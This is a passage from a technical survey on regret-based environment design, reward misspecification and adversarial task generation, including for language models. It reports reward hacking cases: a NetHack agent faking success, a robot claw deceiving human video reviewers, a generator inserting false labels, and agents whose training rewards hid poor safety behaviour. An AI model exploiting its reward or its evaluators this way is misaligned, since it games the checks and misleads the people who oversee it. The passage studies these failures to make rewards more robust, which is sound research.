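1. Let π* be the policy with the highest true return on level θ. The true regret of π is $V(\pi^*;\theta) - V(\pi;\theta)$.
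2. Replacing each true return with the corresponding training return changes it by at most δ. The true regret is therefore at most $\hat V(\pi^*;\theta) - \hat V(\pi;\theta) + 2\delta$.
3. The training return of π* can't exceed the best achievable training return, so $\hat V(\pi^*;\theta) - \hat V(\pi;\theta)$ is at most the training regret of π.

For example, if δ is 0.02, a policy with a training regret of at most 0.05 has a true regret of at most 0.05 + 2 × 0.02 = 0.09. The factor of 2 is necessary in general. If two policies have true returns of 0.6 and 0.4 but both earn 0.5 in training, δ is 0.1, and the worse policy has no training regret but a true regret of 0.2. If the training reward never underrates a policy, one of the two errors disappears and the bound improves to training regret plus δ.

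Researchers who compare reward functions have proved similar results. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) bounds the difference between two returns by the distance between the reward functions, then derives a bound on regret. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (2020) bounds the regret from following a policy that is optimal for a different reward. Training rarely finds an optimal policy, so the more general result in *STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) is more useful here. Its distance ignores changes to a reward function that leave the ranking of policies the same, such as doubling every reward. This distance bounds the worst-case regret over all pairs of policies, from both above and below. The lower bound means that when the distance is large, regret is also large for at least one pair of policies.

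The relevant difference is in returns, because small errors at each step can add up. Suppose the maze's reward function mistakenly gives the mouse 0.01 for each step it spends on a certain cell. Staying there for all 128 steps earns about 1.2, while reaching the cheese earns at most 1, so the error is enough to make the mouse ignore the cheese.

### One exploit makes the bound useless

The bound requires the training return and the true return to be close for *every* policy, including those that exploit loopholes. If an exploit on a single level has a training return of *x* and a true return of *y*, δ is at least *x* − *y*. In the worked example, δ is 1, so the general bound on true regret is 2 and the improved bound is 1. Returns in that example lie between 0 and 1, so neither bound rules anything out. Making loophole levels rarer does not reduce δ, because δ is the largest gap on any level.

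Checking the reward on ordinary behavior does not help much either. Skalse and colleagues point out in *STARC* that a test set measures the reward's accuracy only on data like its own, and optimizing the reward moves the policy away from such data. In *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026) discuss a definition that counts a training reward as a good proxy if it correlates with the true reward in situations that a reference policy visits. This definition lets the two rewards differ arbitrarily in situations the reference policy does not visit. If the reference policy in the worked example is the honest one, the correlation is perfect, even though δ is 1.

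A few faults in a reward function can do a lot of damage. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) generated three small random environments and added a bonus to three state-action pairs in each. The bonus went to the pairs that a poor policy visited most and was large enough to do harm. The optimal policies for the altered rewards ranked at the 19th, 12th and 17th percentiles of true return. This result doesn't show how often accidental faults are so harmful.

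The bound is therefore useful for noise and slight miscalibration. Proving that δ is small would require proving that the level space contains no serious loophole, and the designer usually doesn't know whether it does.

### Exploits that no agent has found

The argument so far has assumed that the adversary has access to the best achievable training return, but practical methods estimate it from what agents have already achieved. If the honest policy has never tried the exploit, its highest return on a loophole level is 0.6, so its estimated regret there is about 0 and the adversary does not prioritize the level. PAIRED also underestimates regret on these levels until its antagonist finds the exploit. Underestimated regret let mice keep the wrong goal in Keys and Chests, but here it protects the honest policy.

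The protection can end if the policy finds the exploit even once. Suppose it does so by chance in one of every 1,000 attempts at a loophole level, and a replay method screens a million random levels once each. About 10,000 of them have the loophole, so the policy finds the exploit about ten times. On each of those ten levels, the highest return is now 1.0 and the estimated regret is about 0.4, so the method stores the level and trains on it repeatedly. ACCEL can also fill its buffer with edited copies of these levels. Under domain randomization, the policy might also find the exploit ten times, but training would not return to those levels.

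Stronger exploration makes such accidents more likely. Dharna and colleagues describe an agent that was supposed to find the Oracle, a character several levels down in the dungeon game NetHack. It succeeded an unprecedented 40% of the time, but without leaving the first level. The agent killed and ate a yellow mold, which made it hallucinate, then waited until a nearby monster looked like the Oracle. The reward function counted this as success. Earlier methods had not found the trick, and the researchers who discovered it suspected that their agent did because it explored more effectively.

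Honest behavior during training may reflect only a lack of skill. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) found that frontier models with no training on the tasks earned high observed rewards while doing poorly on hidden safety objectives. Some of the behavior that looked safe came from misunderstanding the task. UED researchers are trying to develop better regret estimates, which would also remove some of the protection that this lack of skill provides if they measure what is achievable under the flawed reward.

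### Cases from practice

Several of the accounts that Dharna and colleagues collected involve systems that generate their own challenges, including PAIRED. Its developers tried it on a simulated robot, with an adversary that could apply forces throughout an episode. The adversary appeared to distinguish between the two agents, applying stronger forces to the protagonist and making the task easier for the antagonist. This widened the gap between their scores, which PAIRED uses as its estimate of regret, but the wider gap didn't show that the protagonist could have done better under the same conditions. The developers never fully explained how the adversary told the agents apart, though it may have recognized states that only one of them tended to visit.

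In this case, the faulty score was the adversary's own. Something similar happened in ACES, a system in which one language model writes programming puzzles and another labels the skills each puzzle requires. The aim was to collect puzzles for every combination of skills. In a test that started with only three puzzles, the generator added comments that falsely listed skills its code did not use, and the labeler included those skills in its labels. The developers fixed this by hiding the comments from the labeler.

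A hide-and-seek experiment is closer to the worked example because the agents themselves learned to exploit faults in the simulator. Two teams trained against each other in a physics simulator, so each team's progress made the game harder for the other. The seekers learned to climb onto boxes and "surf" them over the hiders' walls, which worked because the simulator let agents push themselves along without touching the ground. The hiders learned to push ramps through the arena's outer wall, where the seekers could not use them. No adversary designed the levels, but competition similarly pushed each team to find strategies that still worked against the other.

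Researchers remembered these anecdotes because they were surprising, so they are weak evidence of how common the problem is. They also don't show whether regret-based selection teaches agents exploits that they wouldn't learn under random selection. To test this, an experimenter could modify a small share of the mouse mazes to include a cell that gives reward by mistake, then compare how often mice learn to use that cell under domain randomization, robust PLR and ACCEL.

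### Using the adversary to find faults

An adversary that seeks out loophole levels could also help the designer repair the reward. Dennis and colleagues hoped that UED would detect troublesome cases before deployment, and faults in the grader are one such case. In the worked example, a reviewer must inspect about 300 random levels for a 95% chance that at least one contains a loophole. If the adversary can measure training regret accurately, the first level it offers against an honest policy contains a loophole.

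Once the policy has learned the exploit, its training regret on loophole levels falls to zero and the adversary moves to other levels, so the current buffer then contains no sign of the fault. A useful audit would therefore keep levels where regret was once high and examine the behavior that brought it down. Checking the levels and their past regret would not be enough, because a loophole level may look ordinary and high regret can also mean that a level is merely difficult.

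Calculating the best honest score independently would provide another warning. In the worked example, that score is 0.6 on a loophole level, but the exploiting policy earns 1.0, so its apparent regret is −0.4. Regret cannot be negative if the calculation, the simulator and the reward are all correct. A shortest-path program can provide this check in small mazes, but the check is much harder for tasks where nobody knows the best honest score.

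*Assisted Robust Reward Design* (He and Dragan, 2021) tests a method that chooses environments to help a designer correct a reward. The method treats the designer's current reward as evidence consistent with more than one possible true reward. It then proposes the environment that should reduce this uncertainty most, the designer revises the reward, and the process repeats. The experiments used a simplified driving task in which a car had to merge into the leftmost lane. With simulated designers, whose true reward the experimenters knew, the proposed environments exposed more regret than random environments or ones that a simple formula rated as difficult. In one proposed environment, a nearly empty road with two other cars, the current reward led to a crash.

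The experimenters also asked 14 robotics experts to design rewards for the task. The method led to fewer violations, such as collisions and driving off the road, than either alternative. It also exposed some failures that broke none of the predefined rules, including near misses that the experts disliked. But the method is not guaranteed to find edge cases, and it works best when the development environments include everything that might occur in deployment. It also requires a lot of computation, because it has to plan the car's behavior for many possible rewards in every candidate environment.

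Auditing works only if the reviewer can recognize an exploit. Dharna and colleagues recount an experiment in which people judged from video whether a robotic claw had grasped an object. The robot learned to place its claw between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be holding the object. The researchers fixed this by adding visual cues that made depth easier to judge. Wang, Tian and colleagues warn in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) that when policies and evaluators repeatedly adapt to each other, they often settle on shared blind spots instead of eliminating them. If an audit's verdicts are fed back into training, the exploits that remain can therefore be the ones its reviewers are worst at noticing.

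## Treating the reward itself as uncertain

The methods described so far take the designer's reward as given. A designer who doubts it can instead supply a set of candidate rewards and look for a policy that does well under all of them. The adversary then picks the reward instead of the level. This line of work comes closest to a theory of robust reward specification, but its guarantees hold only if the set contains the true reward.

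### Choosing a policy before knowing the reward

Regan and Boutilier (2009), in *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes*, explain that exact rewards are hard to write down because people struggle to turn preferences into numbers, would need a number for every action in every state, and easily confuse a state's own reward with the value of what it leads to. Regan and Boutilier therefore replace the single reward function with a set *R* of feasible ones, which gives a **reward-uncertain Markov decision process**. The designer describes the set with linear constraints, for example that the reward for a certain action in a certain state is between 2 and 5.

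The calculation uses **occupancy frequencies**. The occupancy frequency *f*(*s*, *a*) is the expected number of times a policy takes action *a* in state *s*, with later times counting for less. A mouse that reaches the cheese on step 20 has an occupancy frequency of about 0.981 for the move that collects it. The expected return is each reward multiplied by its occupancy frequency and added up, or $r \cdot f$ for short. Because *f* does not depend on the reward, one set of frequencies gives a policy's return under every candidate reward. The minimax-regret policy solves

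$$\min_{f}\;\max_{r \in R}\;\max_{g}\;(r \cdot g - r \cdot f)$$

where *g* is the best policy for the reward that the adversary picks. If the solution has a value of δ, no policy can do better by more than δ, whichever reward in *R* is the true one.

Suppose a delivery robot can cut across a lawn, and the designer doesn't know whether the owner minds. There are two candidate rewards and three policies:

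| Policy | Return if the owner doesn't mind | Return if the owner minds | Lowest return | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short path across the lawn | 10 | −10 | −10 | 16 |
| Careful path along the edge | 8 | 5 | 5 | 2 |
| Stay at the depot | 6 | 6 | 6 | 4 |

Maximin selects staying at the depot, because 6 is the highest guaranteed return. Minimax regret selects the careful path, which earns 1 less than staying if the owner minds but 2 more if not. If the robot may randomize, it can reduce its largest expected regret slightly, to about 1.9, by taking the short path on one trip in 17 and the careful path on the others. Adding rewards that lie between the two candidates would change nothing, because regret is always largest at one of the two candidates.

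In ATLAS, which varied tasks as well as grids, the policy received a description of its task. Here the policy never learns which reward is true, so its regret is irreducible, as in the T-maze, unless the designer provides more information.

The bound of 2 also does not cover rewards that the designer left out of the set. If the careful path runs through a neighbor's flower bed and its true return is −20, while staying still earns 6, the robot's true regret is at least 26. A larger set would cover more such cases, but minimax regret never falls as the set grows, and when the set includes almost every reward, the bound is too weak to be useful.

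### Letting regret choose the questions

An algorithm can find the minimax-regret policy without checking every reward in the set. It keeps a short list of troublesome rewards and repeats three steps:

1. Find the policy whose largest regret is smallest for the rewards on the list.
2. Search the whole set for the reward under which this policy has the most regret.
3. If that regret is larger than any on the list, add the reward and return to step 1. Otherwise, stop.

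The search in step 2 is slow, and Regan and Boutilier could solve it exactly only for small problems. Oh and Kim (2011), in *A Geometric Traversal Algorithm for Reward-Uncertain MDPs*, note that the overall problem is NP-hard. They reduce the work by first listing every policy that is optimal for at least one feasible reward, since the adversary never needs to compare against any other. Each of these policies is optimal in its own region of the reward set, and their algorithm moves between neighboring regions until it has found them all. In their experiments, this was orders of magnitude faster than the previous method.

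The same calculation helps determine what to ask the designer. Regan and Boutilier use yes-or-no questions about one reward value at a time, such as whether an action in a given state is worth at least 3. Each answer halves the range of possible values. The algorithm multiplies the width of each range by the action's occupancy frequency under the current policy or the adversary's comparison policy, whichever is higher, and asks about the range with the largest product. A range of width 1 with an occupancy frequency of 0.5 therefore takes priority over a range of width 10 with a frequency of 0.01.

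In 20 random problems with 50 reward values each, this procedure found a provably optimal policy after fewer than 100 questions on average. About two thirds of the original uncertainty about the rewards remained, but it no longer affected the choice of policy. In a second experiment, the task was to divide computing resources between two servers, with 900 reward values. Regret fell almost to zero after 200 questions, which covered 12% of the values. When the experimenters used maximin to choose the policies and questions, the questions covered 68%.

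The procedure assumes correct answers. One mistaken answer can remove the true reward from the set, and the guarantee then no longer applies.

### A stated reward as evidence

Designers usually write one reward function, not a set. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) proposes a way to get a set from that one function. It treats the stated reward as evidence about the true one, and interprets it in light of the environments the designer had in mind.

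"Inverse Reward Design" gives the example of a robot that has to reach a target. Its designer expects dirt paths and grass, and writes a reward that favors dirt. The robot then encounters lava, which the reward doesn't mention, so a robot that took the reward literally would have no reason to avoid it. But the omission isn't evidence that lava is safe, because the designer tested the reward only in places without lava, where a reward with a huge penalty for lava would have produced the same behavior.

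**Inverse reward design** assumes that designers tend to choose rewards that lead to good behavior in the training environment. If $\tilde w$ is the stated reward, *w* a candidate for the true one and $\tilde M$ the training environment, then

$$P(\tilde w \mid w, \tilde M) \propto \exp\big(\beta\,V_w(\tilde w)\big)$$

Here $V_w(\tilde w)$ is the return, measured by *w*, of a robot that follows $\tilde w$ in $\tilde M$. A higher β means a more reliable designer. Bayes' rule turns this likelihood into a probability for each candidate *w*. The normalizing constant is hard to compute because it depends on what the robot would have done under every other reward the designer could have written, so the method approximates it.

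The probabilities help only if the robot plans cautiously. A robot that maximizes expected reward acts on the average of the candidate rewards. If large penalties and large bonuses for lava are equally likely, they cancel out, and the robot drives through the lava. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead have the robot sample candidate rewards and choose the route whose lowest reward across the samples is highest.

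This worst case needs a reference point, because adding a constant to one candidate reward can change which option has the best worst case. If the robot in the lawn example measures returns relative to staying, the careful path has a worst case of −1 and staying has 0, so the robot stays. If it measures them relative to the careful path, staying has a worst case of −2 and the careful path has 0, so the robot takes the careful path. Regret avoids this arbitrary choice by measuring each return relative to the best one achievable under the same reward. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried three other reference points and found that the typical behavior from training worked best.

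"Inverse Reward Design" tested its method in grid worlds where lava covered 5% of the test maps and none of the training maps. Robots that used the method entered lava much less often than robots that took the reward literally, even when they had no lava detector and received only 50 noisy measurements of each cell. In another test, two sensors agreed in training, but lava later produced the same reading as the target on one sensor and the same reading as grass on the other. The robot using inverse reward design went to a target on which both sensors agreed. All the methods did worse when the designer's reward relied on a terrain classifier, because the classifier sometimes labeled lava as the target.

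The designer has to supply a family of candidate rewards, and in these experiments each candidate was a weighted sum of known features. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warn that the method can't be expected to work unless the family includes a reasonable approximation to the true reward. If the robot represented terrain by its color values, for example, no weighted sum of them might express that lava is bad and both grass and dirt are acceptable. The robot would then be choosing cautiously among candidates that were all wrong. Caution has a drawback even when the family is adequate, because a robot that avoids everything unfamiliar would avoid an unexpected pot of gold as well as lava.

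### Evidence from more than one environment

Evidence from a single environment leaves many candidate rewards plausible. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan, 2018) lets the designer write a separate reward for each environment without considering whether it works in the others. The algorithm treats these rewards as independent evidence and multiplies the probabilities to infer a common reward.

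They compared this with the usual practice of tuning one reward for all environments at once, in studies with 30 people designing rewards for a grid world and 60 designing them for a robot arm near a person and a vase. On average, designing separate rewards took 51.4% less time and led to 69.8% less regret in new environments. In further tests with more varied sets of environments, the benefits were smaller but still substantial. The advantage was clearest when each environment contained three or four of the five relevant features. With only two, the task was easy either way, and with all five, designing a reward for one environment was as hard as designing one for all of them. Participants were shown the behavior they were supposed to produce, so the studies did not test whether people know what they want.

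Some preferences never affect the best behavior in the training environment, however carefully the designer tunes the reward. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a program that buys plane tickets. The customer dislikes both layovers and overnight flights, but the best training option is a cheap nonstop daytime flight, so the stated reward gives no information about how much the customer would pay to avoid flying overnight. The paper's method therefore asks the designer to choose between a few rewards that lead to different *suboptimal* flights. In simulations, random questions did better than ordinary inverse reward design after as few as five answers, and well-chosen questions did better still. The method could infer even a true reward with hundreds of interactions between features by asking only about simple weighted sums.

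Another option is to choose informative environments, as in He and Dragan's assisted reward design. Their method assumes that one reward in its family produces the desired behavior in every development and deployment environment. A designer who notices a missing feature can add it, and the algorithm then reinterprets all the earlier rewards in the larger family. This helps when the true reward lay outside the original family, but only if some environment reveals the omission.

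Kleine Buening, Villin and Dimitrakakis (2024), in *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, connect this work directly to UED. Their algorithm keeps probabilities over reward functions and chooses the environment *T* that solves

$$\max_{T}\;\min_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}_{r \sim P}\,[\text{Regret}_{T,r}(\pi)]$$

The algorithm chooses the environment where even the best compromise between the candidate rewards has the most expected regret. A human expert then demonstrates the task there, and the algorithm updates its probabilities for the candidate rewards. In one example, the expert always walked to the nearest of three goals while avoiding lava. Demonstrations in a fixed maze would have revealed only one goal, but demonstrations in a sequence of chosen mazes revealed all three and most of the lava.

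Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that if this maximum is zero, planning with the average of the candidate rewards is optimal in every available environment. But the expectation is over the algorithm's beliefs, so if those beliefs exclude the true reward, the maximum can be zero while true regret is large.

### Changes to a reward that never matter

As the designer adds environments, fewer candidates remain that would produce the same behavior in all of them. A classic theorem describes what would remain if the environments included every possible set of dynamics. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, studied reward shaping, the practice of adding extra rewards to guide learning. They proved that an extra reward leaves the optimal policies unchanged if it has the form

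$$F(s,a,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

where *s* and *s*′ are the states before and after a move, and the potential Φ assigns a number to each state.

The reason is that the extra rewards cancel. Over an episode, the discounted total is

$$\big(\gamma\Phi(s_1)-\Phi(s_0)\big)+\gamma\big(\gamma\Phi(s_2)-\Phi(s_1)\big)+\dots = -\Phi(s_0)$$

if the potential is zero once the episode ends. The total depends only on the starting state, which the policy doesn't control. Every policy's return from that state shifts by the same amount, so regret doesn't change at all. The lowest return on a set of levels can change, however, because different levels may have different starting states.

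Suppose a cell near the cheese has a potential of 0.1 and all others have 0. With γ = 0.999, the mouse gets 0.0999 for entering the cell and loses 0.1 for leaving it on the next step. That loss is also worth 0.0999 after discounting, so walking in and out gains nothing. A plain bonus for entering the cell would reward the mouse for going in and out repeatedly. Ng and colleagues trace some well-known bugs in shaped rewards to bonuses that don't come from a potential.

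Conversely, an added reward that does not have this form can make the optimal policy wrong under some dynamics, unless the designer knows something more about the environment. The only other harmless change in the theorem is multiplying all rewards by a positive number. This severely limits reward specification across unrestricted tasks, because almost any error in the reward will make the optimal policy wrong in some task.

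Restricting the tasks makes more errors harmless, just as the missing lava penalty was harmless in places without lava. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) extends the theorem by describing every change to the reward that preserves the optimal policies in a given task. To rely on this, the designer has to know which tasks will come up.

### Every reward that correlates with the stated one

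A recent method by Liu and colleagues builds the set of rewards from a statistical assumption instead of a list of features. They start with a stated reward and a *reference policy*, an existing policy whose behavior the designer considers acceptable. They assume that the true reward has correlation ρ with the stated one in the situations the reference policy visits. They then search for the policy with the highest return under the worst reward that fits this assumption.

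Comparing such rewards requires a common scale, so Liu and colleagues give each one a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 under the reference policy. Any reward in the set is then ρ times the stated reward plus $\sqrt{1-\rho^2}$ times a component unrelated to it. The adversary can choose only the unrelated component, and it does most harm by penalizing whatever the new policy does more often than the reference policy. This gives a formula for the worst case:

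$$\rho\,m - \sqrt{1-\rho^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2 - m^2}$$

Here *m* is the policy's average stated reward, and χ² measures how far its occupancy frequencies differ from those of the reference policy. With ρ = 0.8, a policy with *m* = 1 and χ² = 2 has a worst case of 0.8 − 0.6 × 1 = 0.2. A more aggressive policy with *m* = 2 and χ² = 20 has a worst case of 1.6 − 0.6 × 4 = −0.8. The reference policy always scores 0, so a positive worst case guarantees an improvement over it if the true reward is in the set.

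If a policy does something that the reference policy never does, χ² is infinite. Suppose the reference policy is the honest policy from the earlier example, in which 1% of levels have a loophole. For any ρ below 1, the formula then rules out the exploit, even though nobody has identified the loophole. It would also rule out a good strategy that the reference policy never uses.

Liu and colleagues compared their max-min method with ORPO, an earlier method that also penalizes departures from a reference policy. The table gives average results, scaled so that the reference policy scores 0.

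| Environment | Flaw in the stated reward | True reward, ORPO | True reward, max-min | Worst case, ORPO | Worst case, max-min |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic control | Counts speed instead of commuting time | 16.9 | 12.7 | −19,600 | −268 |
| Pandemic policy | Omits political cost | −1.0 | 1.3 | −5,310,000 | −63 |
| Blood sugar control | Counts the patient's costs instead of blood sugar | 6,000 | 6,300 | −27.5 | −1.7 |
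| Watering tomatoes | Gives a bonus at the sprinkler | 6.3 | 4.6 | −1.5 | −1.4 |
| Language model training | Uses a small model to judge answers instead of a large one | 8.3 | 5.4 | −1.8 | −0.1 |

The max-min method had a better worst case than ORPO in all five environments, but a lower true reward in three. The comparison of true rewards somewhat favors ORPO, because the experimenters used the true reward to choose ORPO's settings. More seriously, every worst case was negative. Copying the reference policy would have scored 0, so training did not find the best max-min policy, and the theorem does not guarantee that any of these policies improves on the reference policy. All five max-min policies did improve on it under the true reward.

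A variant of the method narrows the set by assuming that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features. Liu and colleagues tested it in two environments, and its worst case over this smaller set was positive in both, at 0.20 for traffic and 0.65 for the pandemic. They then recalculated the worst case using the features of the true reward, some of which the designer had overlooked when stating the reward. It fell to −0.12 for traffic and −0.17 for the pandemic, so the guarantee no longer held.

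The full method doesn't need a list of features, but it does need a value for the correlation ρ. If the true correlation is lower than the designer assumes, the true reward may be worse than the calculated worst case. If the designer assumes too low a value, the policy becomes too cautious to be useful. In the tomato environment, the reference policy earned a true reward of 6.0 before rescaling. The max-min policy earned 8.2 with ρ = 0.4, but only 0.1 with ρ = 0.1 and 0.4 with ρ = 0.9. Liu and colleagues chose ρ by comparing worst cases, but they concede that there is no principled way to choose it. Each value of ρ also defines a different set of rewards.

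They suggest that a designer could estimate ρ by scoring a sample of the reference policy's behavior by hand. Such a sample can't reveal errors in situations the reference policy doesn't visit, so the method still relies on the penalty for unfamiliar behavior. That penalty is only as good as the network that detects such behavior. In the pandemic and blood sugar environments, the network flagged no unfamiliar behavior for any policy, possibly because it failed to detect it.

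Liu and colleagues also suggest applying minimax regret to ρ itself. For each value of ρ, a policy's regret would be the difference between the best achievable worst-case performance and its own, and training would minimize the largest difference across values of ρ. They propose adapting prioritized level replay for this, so that the adversary would choose how far to trust the stated reward.

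## Adversarial task generation for language models

The UED formalism also applies when the policy is a language model. In *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models*, Li, Jin and colleagues (2026) define the model's environment as a partially observable Markov decision process. The actions are mostly text, and the model bases each one on everything it has read and written so far. A level can be a single prompt, a code repository with a bug to fix, or a simulated workplace with a database and tools. The adversary is usually a language model that writes these tasks, and it may be the same model that must solve them.

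When a language model generates the levels, the level space is whatever the model can write, so nobody can describe it in advance the way a designer describes 13-by-13 mazes. Levels also often include their own scoring. The mazes always gave a reward of 1 for reaching the cheese, but a model that writes a programming task may also write its tests, so each level can have a different mistake in its reward. Finally, no program computes the best achievable score for an essay the way a shortest-path program does for a maze, so a regret-based method needs a substitute.

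*Adversarial Environment Generation for Learning to Navigate the Web* (Gur, Jaques and colleagues, 2021) was an early step in this direction, though its agents were not yet language models. An adversary assembled websites from 40 building blocks, such as menus, forms and shopping carts, and a program checked whether the agents filled in the right fields. The method estimated regret as the better of two agents' scores minus their average, so whichever agent scored higher played the role of the antagonist in PAIRED. On some tasks, the agents succeeded more than 80% of the time on unfamiliar sites, as measured by the same kind of program. Gur and colleagues concede that such training is not guaranteed to converge in practice.

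### eva

Ye, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Reinforcement Post-Training Beyond Static Human Prompts*, brought regret to the training of chat models. Such training normally uses a fixed list of prompts and a reward model, which is a network that predicts how much people would like an answer. Their method, eva, changes the prompts as training proceeds. A *creator* picks and rewrites them, and a *solver*, the model in training, answers them. Each round has five steps:

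1. The solver writes several answers to each prompt, and the reward model scores them.
2. The creator calculates the gap between the best and worst scores for each prompt. In the version that updates prompts continuously, it uses the gap between the best score and the average.
3. The creator samples prompts with probability proportional to this gap.
4. A language model rewrites the sampled prompts, making them more demanding or branching out to related ones.
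5. The solver trains on the new prompts with an ordinary preference-learning algorithm.

This is much like ACCEL with a language model doing the editing. If four answers to a prompt score 0.9, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.2, the gap is 0.7 by the first formula and 0.4 by the second. If all four score 0.8, the gap is zero by both. The gap, like MaxMC, is also zero for a prompt that the solver always fails in the same way.

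The main experiments started from Gemma-2-9B, a nine-billion-parameter model, and 10,000 prompts. On Arena-Hard, a benchmark of 500 difficult requests, the model's win rate rose from 41.3% to 51.6% after training with a standard algorithm, then to 60.1% after a further round with eva. Using new human prompts instead of eva in that round gave 59.8%. On another benchmark, AlpacaEval 2.0, eva added only 0.3 points.

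Most of the Arena-Hard gain came from rewriting prompts, not from using regret to choose them. Rewriting prompts chosen uniformly at random raised the win rate to 57.5%, so choosing them by the best-to-worst gap in their scores accounts for only 2.6 of the 8.5 points gained. Choosing them by the variance of their scores gave 54.8%. Variance and the best-to-worst gap usually rank prompts similarly, so the five-point difference between them suggests that some of the variation in these results is due to chance.

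Ye and colleagues note that at a local equilibrium, the solver would follow a locally minimax-regret policy. The algorithm does not guarantee this, because it estimates regret from a handful of answers and the creator samples and rewrites prompts instead of finding the worst ones. The training reward came from a fixed reward model that the method treats as correct. The benchmarks used other language models as judges, so they measured performance separately from the reward model, but not directly against human opinion. Ye and colleagues also warn that eva can produce prompts unlike the reward model's training data, which may make its scores unreliable.

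eva is now mostly of historical interest. Newer systems often replace the reward model with a program that checks the result, and their adversaries write entire environments.

### SPADE

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *SPADE*, come closest to a version of PAIRED for language models. One model plays both roles. As the designer, it reads a passage from a large collection of documents and writes a Python program that sets up a task, responds to each action and issues rewards. It also writes a hint, a few sentences of strategy that must not reveal the answer. As the agent, it attempts the task 16 times with the hint and 16 times without, and the estimate of regret is

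$$\text{average score with the hint} - \text{average score without it}$$

With the hint, the average rose from 0 to 1 in one task and from 0.30 to 0.65 in another. The hinted agent takes the place of PAIRED's antagonist. Unlike eva's gap, this regret estimate can be high on a task the agent has never solved unaided.

Liu, Yu and colleagues prove that if the designer's reward is exactly this difference, the agent has no regret on any valid environment at a pure equilibrium, where neither side randomizes over strategies. If the agent had regret on the tasks the designer offers, it could gain by learning to do unaided what it does with the hint, so at equilibrium it has none. If any other task had a positive difference, the designer would gain by offering that one instead. The proof assumes that hints always raise the agent to the best achievable score and that the agent can learn to match that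 score unaided.

The actual system departs from these assumptions. With the two smaller models in the experiments, the measured difference was negative for long stretches, which can happen when hints mislead the agent. Regret also makes up only 40% of the designer's reward. The other 60% depends on difficulty and is highest when the agent wins between 40% and 60% of the time. Like learnability, the difficulty part favors games of pure chance. Liu, Yu and colleagues state they have not proved that their method gives an optimal curriculum.

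The reward comes from a program check, but the designer writes the program. SPADE tests whether the code runs. For tasks that involve tools, a language model also checks that some tool can satisfy each condition for success. The designer's instructions warn about conditions that are true from the start, such as requiring at least five monitors in an inventory that begins with eight, because the agent then gets credit for doing nothing. This credit doesn't raise the estimated regret, since the agent gets it with or without the hint, but a loophole that the agent finds only with the hint would.

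The largest experiment used a Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters. Its average score on eight benchmarks in mathematics, science, code and reasoning rose from 50.2 to 58.3, compared with 53.0 after training on RLVE, a fixed set of hand-built environments. In a separate run on tool use, its score on ACEBench-Agent rose from 62.0 to 75.9. None of these benchmarks appeared in training, so the gains extend beyond the training environments. But the results don't show whether the agent deserved its scores in the generated environments.

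Other runs changed parts of the system. A designer rewarded for tasks whose success rate differed from the recent average reached 55.9. This comparison favors SPADE's reward as a whole but doesn't isolate the effect of regret, because it also includes the difficulty term. A fixed set of environments from the stronger GPT-5.5 gave 53.0. A run that neither trained the designer nor kept a memory of past environments scored 40.5, well below the untrained model. Without the documents, the designer at one point produced the same rotating-maze task 41 times in a row.

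### Writing environments for other agents

In *COvolve*, the language model GPT-5.2 writes both the environments and the policies, which are Python programs. In each round, it proposes several changes to the latest policy and keeps the version that does best in the latest environment. The system then tests all policies so far in all environments so far, and calculates how often to use each policy so that the lowest success rate across these environments is as high as possible. Next, GPT-5.2 proposes new environments, and the system keeps the one where this mixture of policies does worst.

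Suppose one policy succeeds 100% of the time in environment A and 20% in environment B, and another succeeds 40% in A and 80% in B. The second policy alone has a worst case of 40%. Using the first policy in a third of episodes and the second in the rest gives 60% in both environments, which is the highest worst case any mix of the two policies can achieve.

This is maximin, so *COvolve* needs hand-written functions to keep out impossible environments. It leaves regret to future work, but if each environment has some policy that always succeeds there, regret is one minus the success rate, so the maximin mixture also minimizes the largest regret. This holds only for the environments generated so far and mixtures of the policies found so far. The result may not apply in the driving simulator, where other road users behave erratically and perfect success may be impossible.

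In a simulated town not used in training, the mixture scored 0.71 out of 1, the latest policy alone scored 0.62, and a policy picked at random from all those generated scored 0.13. The mixture and the latest policy both scored 1.00 on three standard grid tasks, which were easier than the generated ones. These averages come from only two runs. The simulator's success check supplied both the training reward and the test score, so the tests measured generalization but not whether the reward was right.

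*Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* uses an ordinary reinforcement-learning network as the agent and a language model, Qwen3-235B, only to write levels. The agent plays Craftax, a survival game in which it gathers resources, makes tools and fights down through dungeons. The system picks an earlier level that the agent mostly solves, favoring levels with high learnability, and gives the language model that level's description and the agent's success rates. The language model then writes a variation, for example by removing a workbench that had made crafting easier.

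The game's own program supplies the reward, with a bonus for achieving the level's goal. Without the bonus, agents ignored the goal and collected easy rewards for actions such as eating. This also gave the language model misleading feedback, because a level whose goal the agent ignored looked the same as one that was too hard. The bonus is at least twice the agent's recent average return in the real game.

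After two billion steps, the agent's mean return on 1,024 new worlds was 48.55. Ordinary training without a curriculum reached 41.59, and none of the other alternatives, including the established UED methods, did better in this game. The agent defeated a gnome warrior in 15% of episodes, while agents trained by the other methods never did. When the language model was given no information about the agent's progress, the return was 41.12. The tests used the original game, so the bonus could not inflate the results. Selecting by learnability provides no guarantee about the agent's regret.

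### A model that redesigns its own training

In *From Trainee to Trainer*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) let a small language model, Qwen3-4B, adjust the generator of its own training tasks. Each task was to plan paths for several characters on a grid so that they reached their goals without colliding or falling into holes. After each of three rounds of training, the model read a breakdown of its failures and, for each of eight grid sizes, set the share of the 4,000 training tasks, the density of holes, and how often a character had to wait for another to pass.

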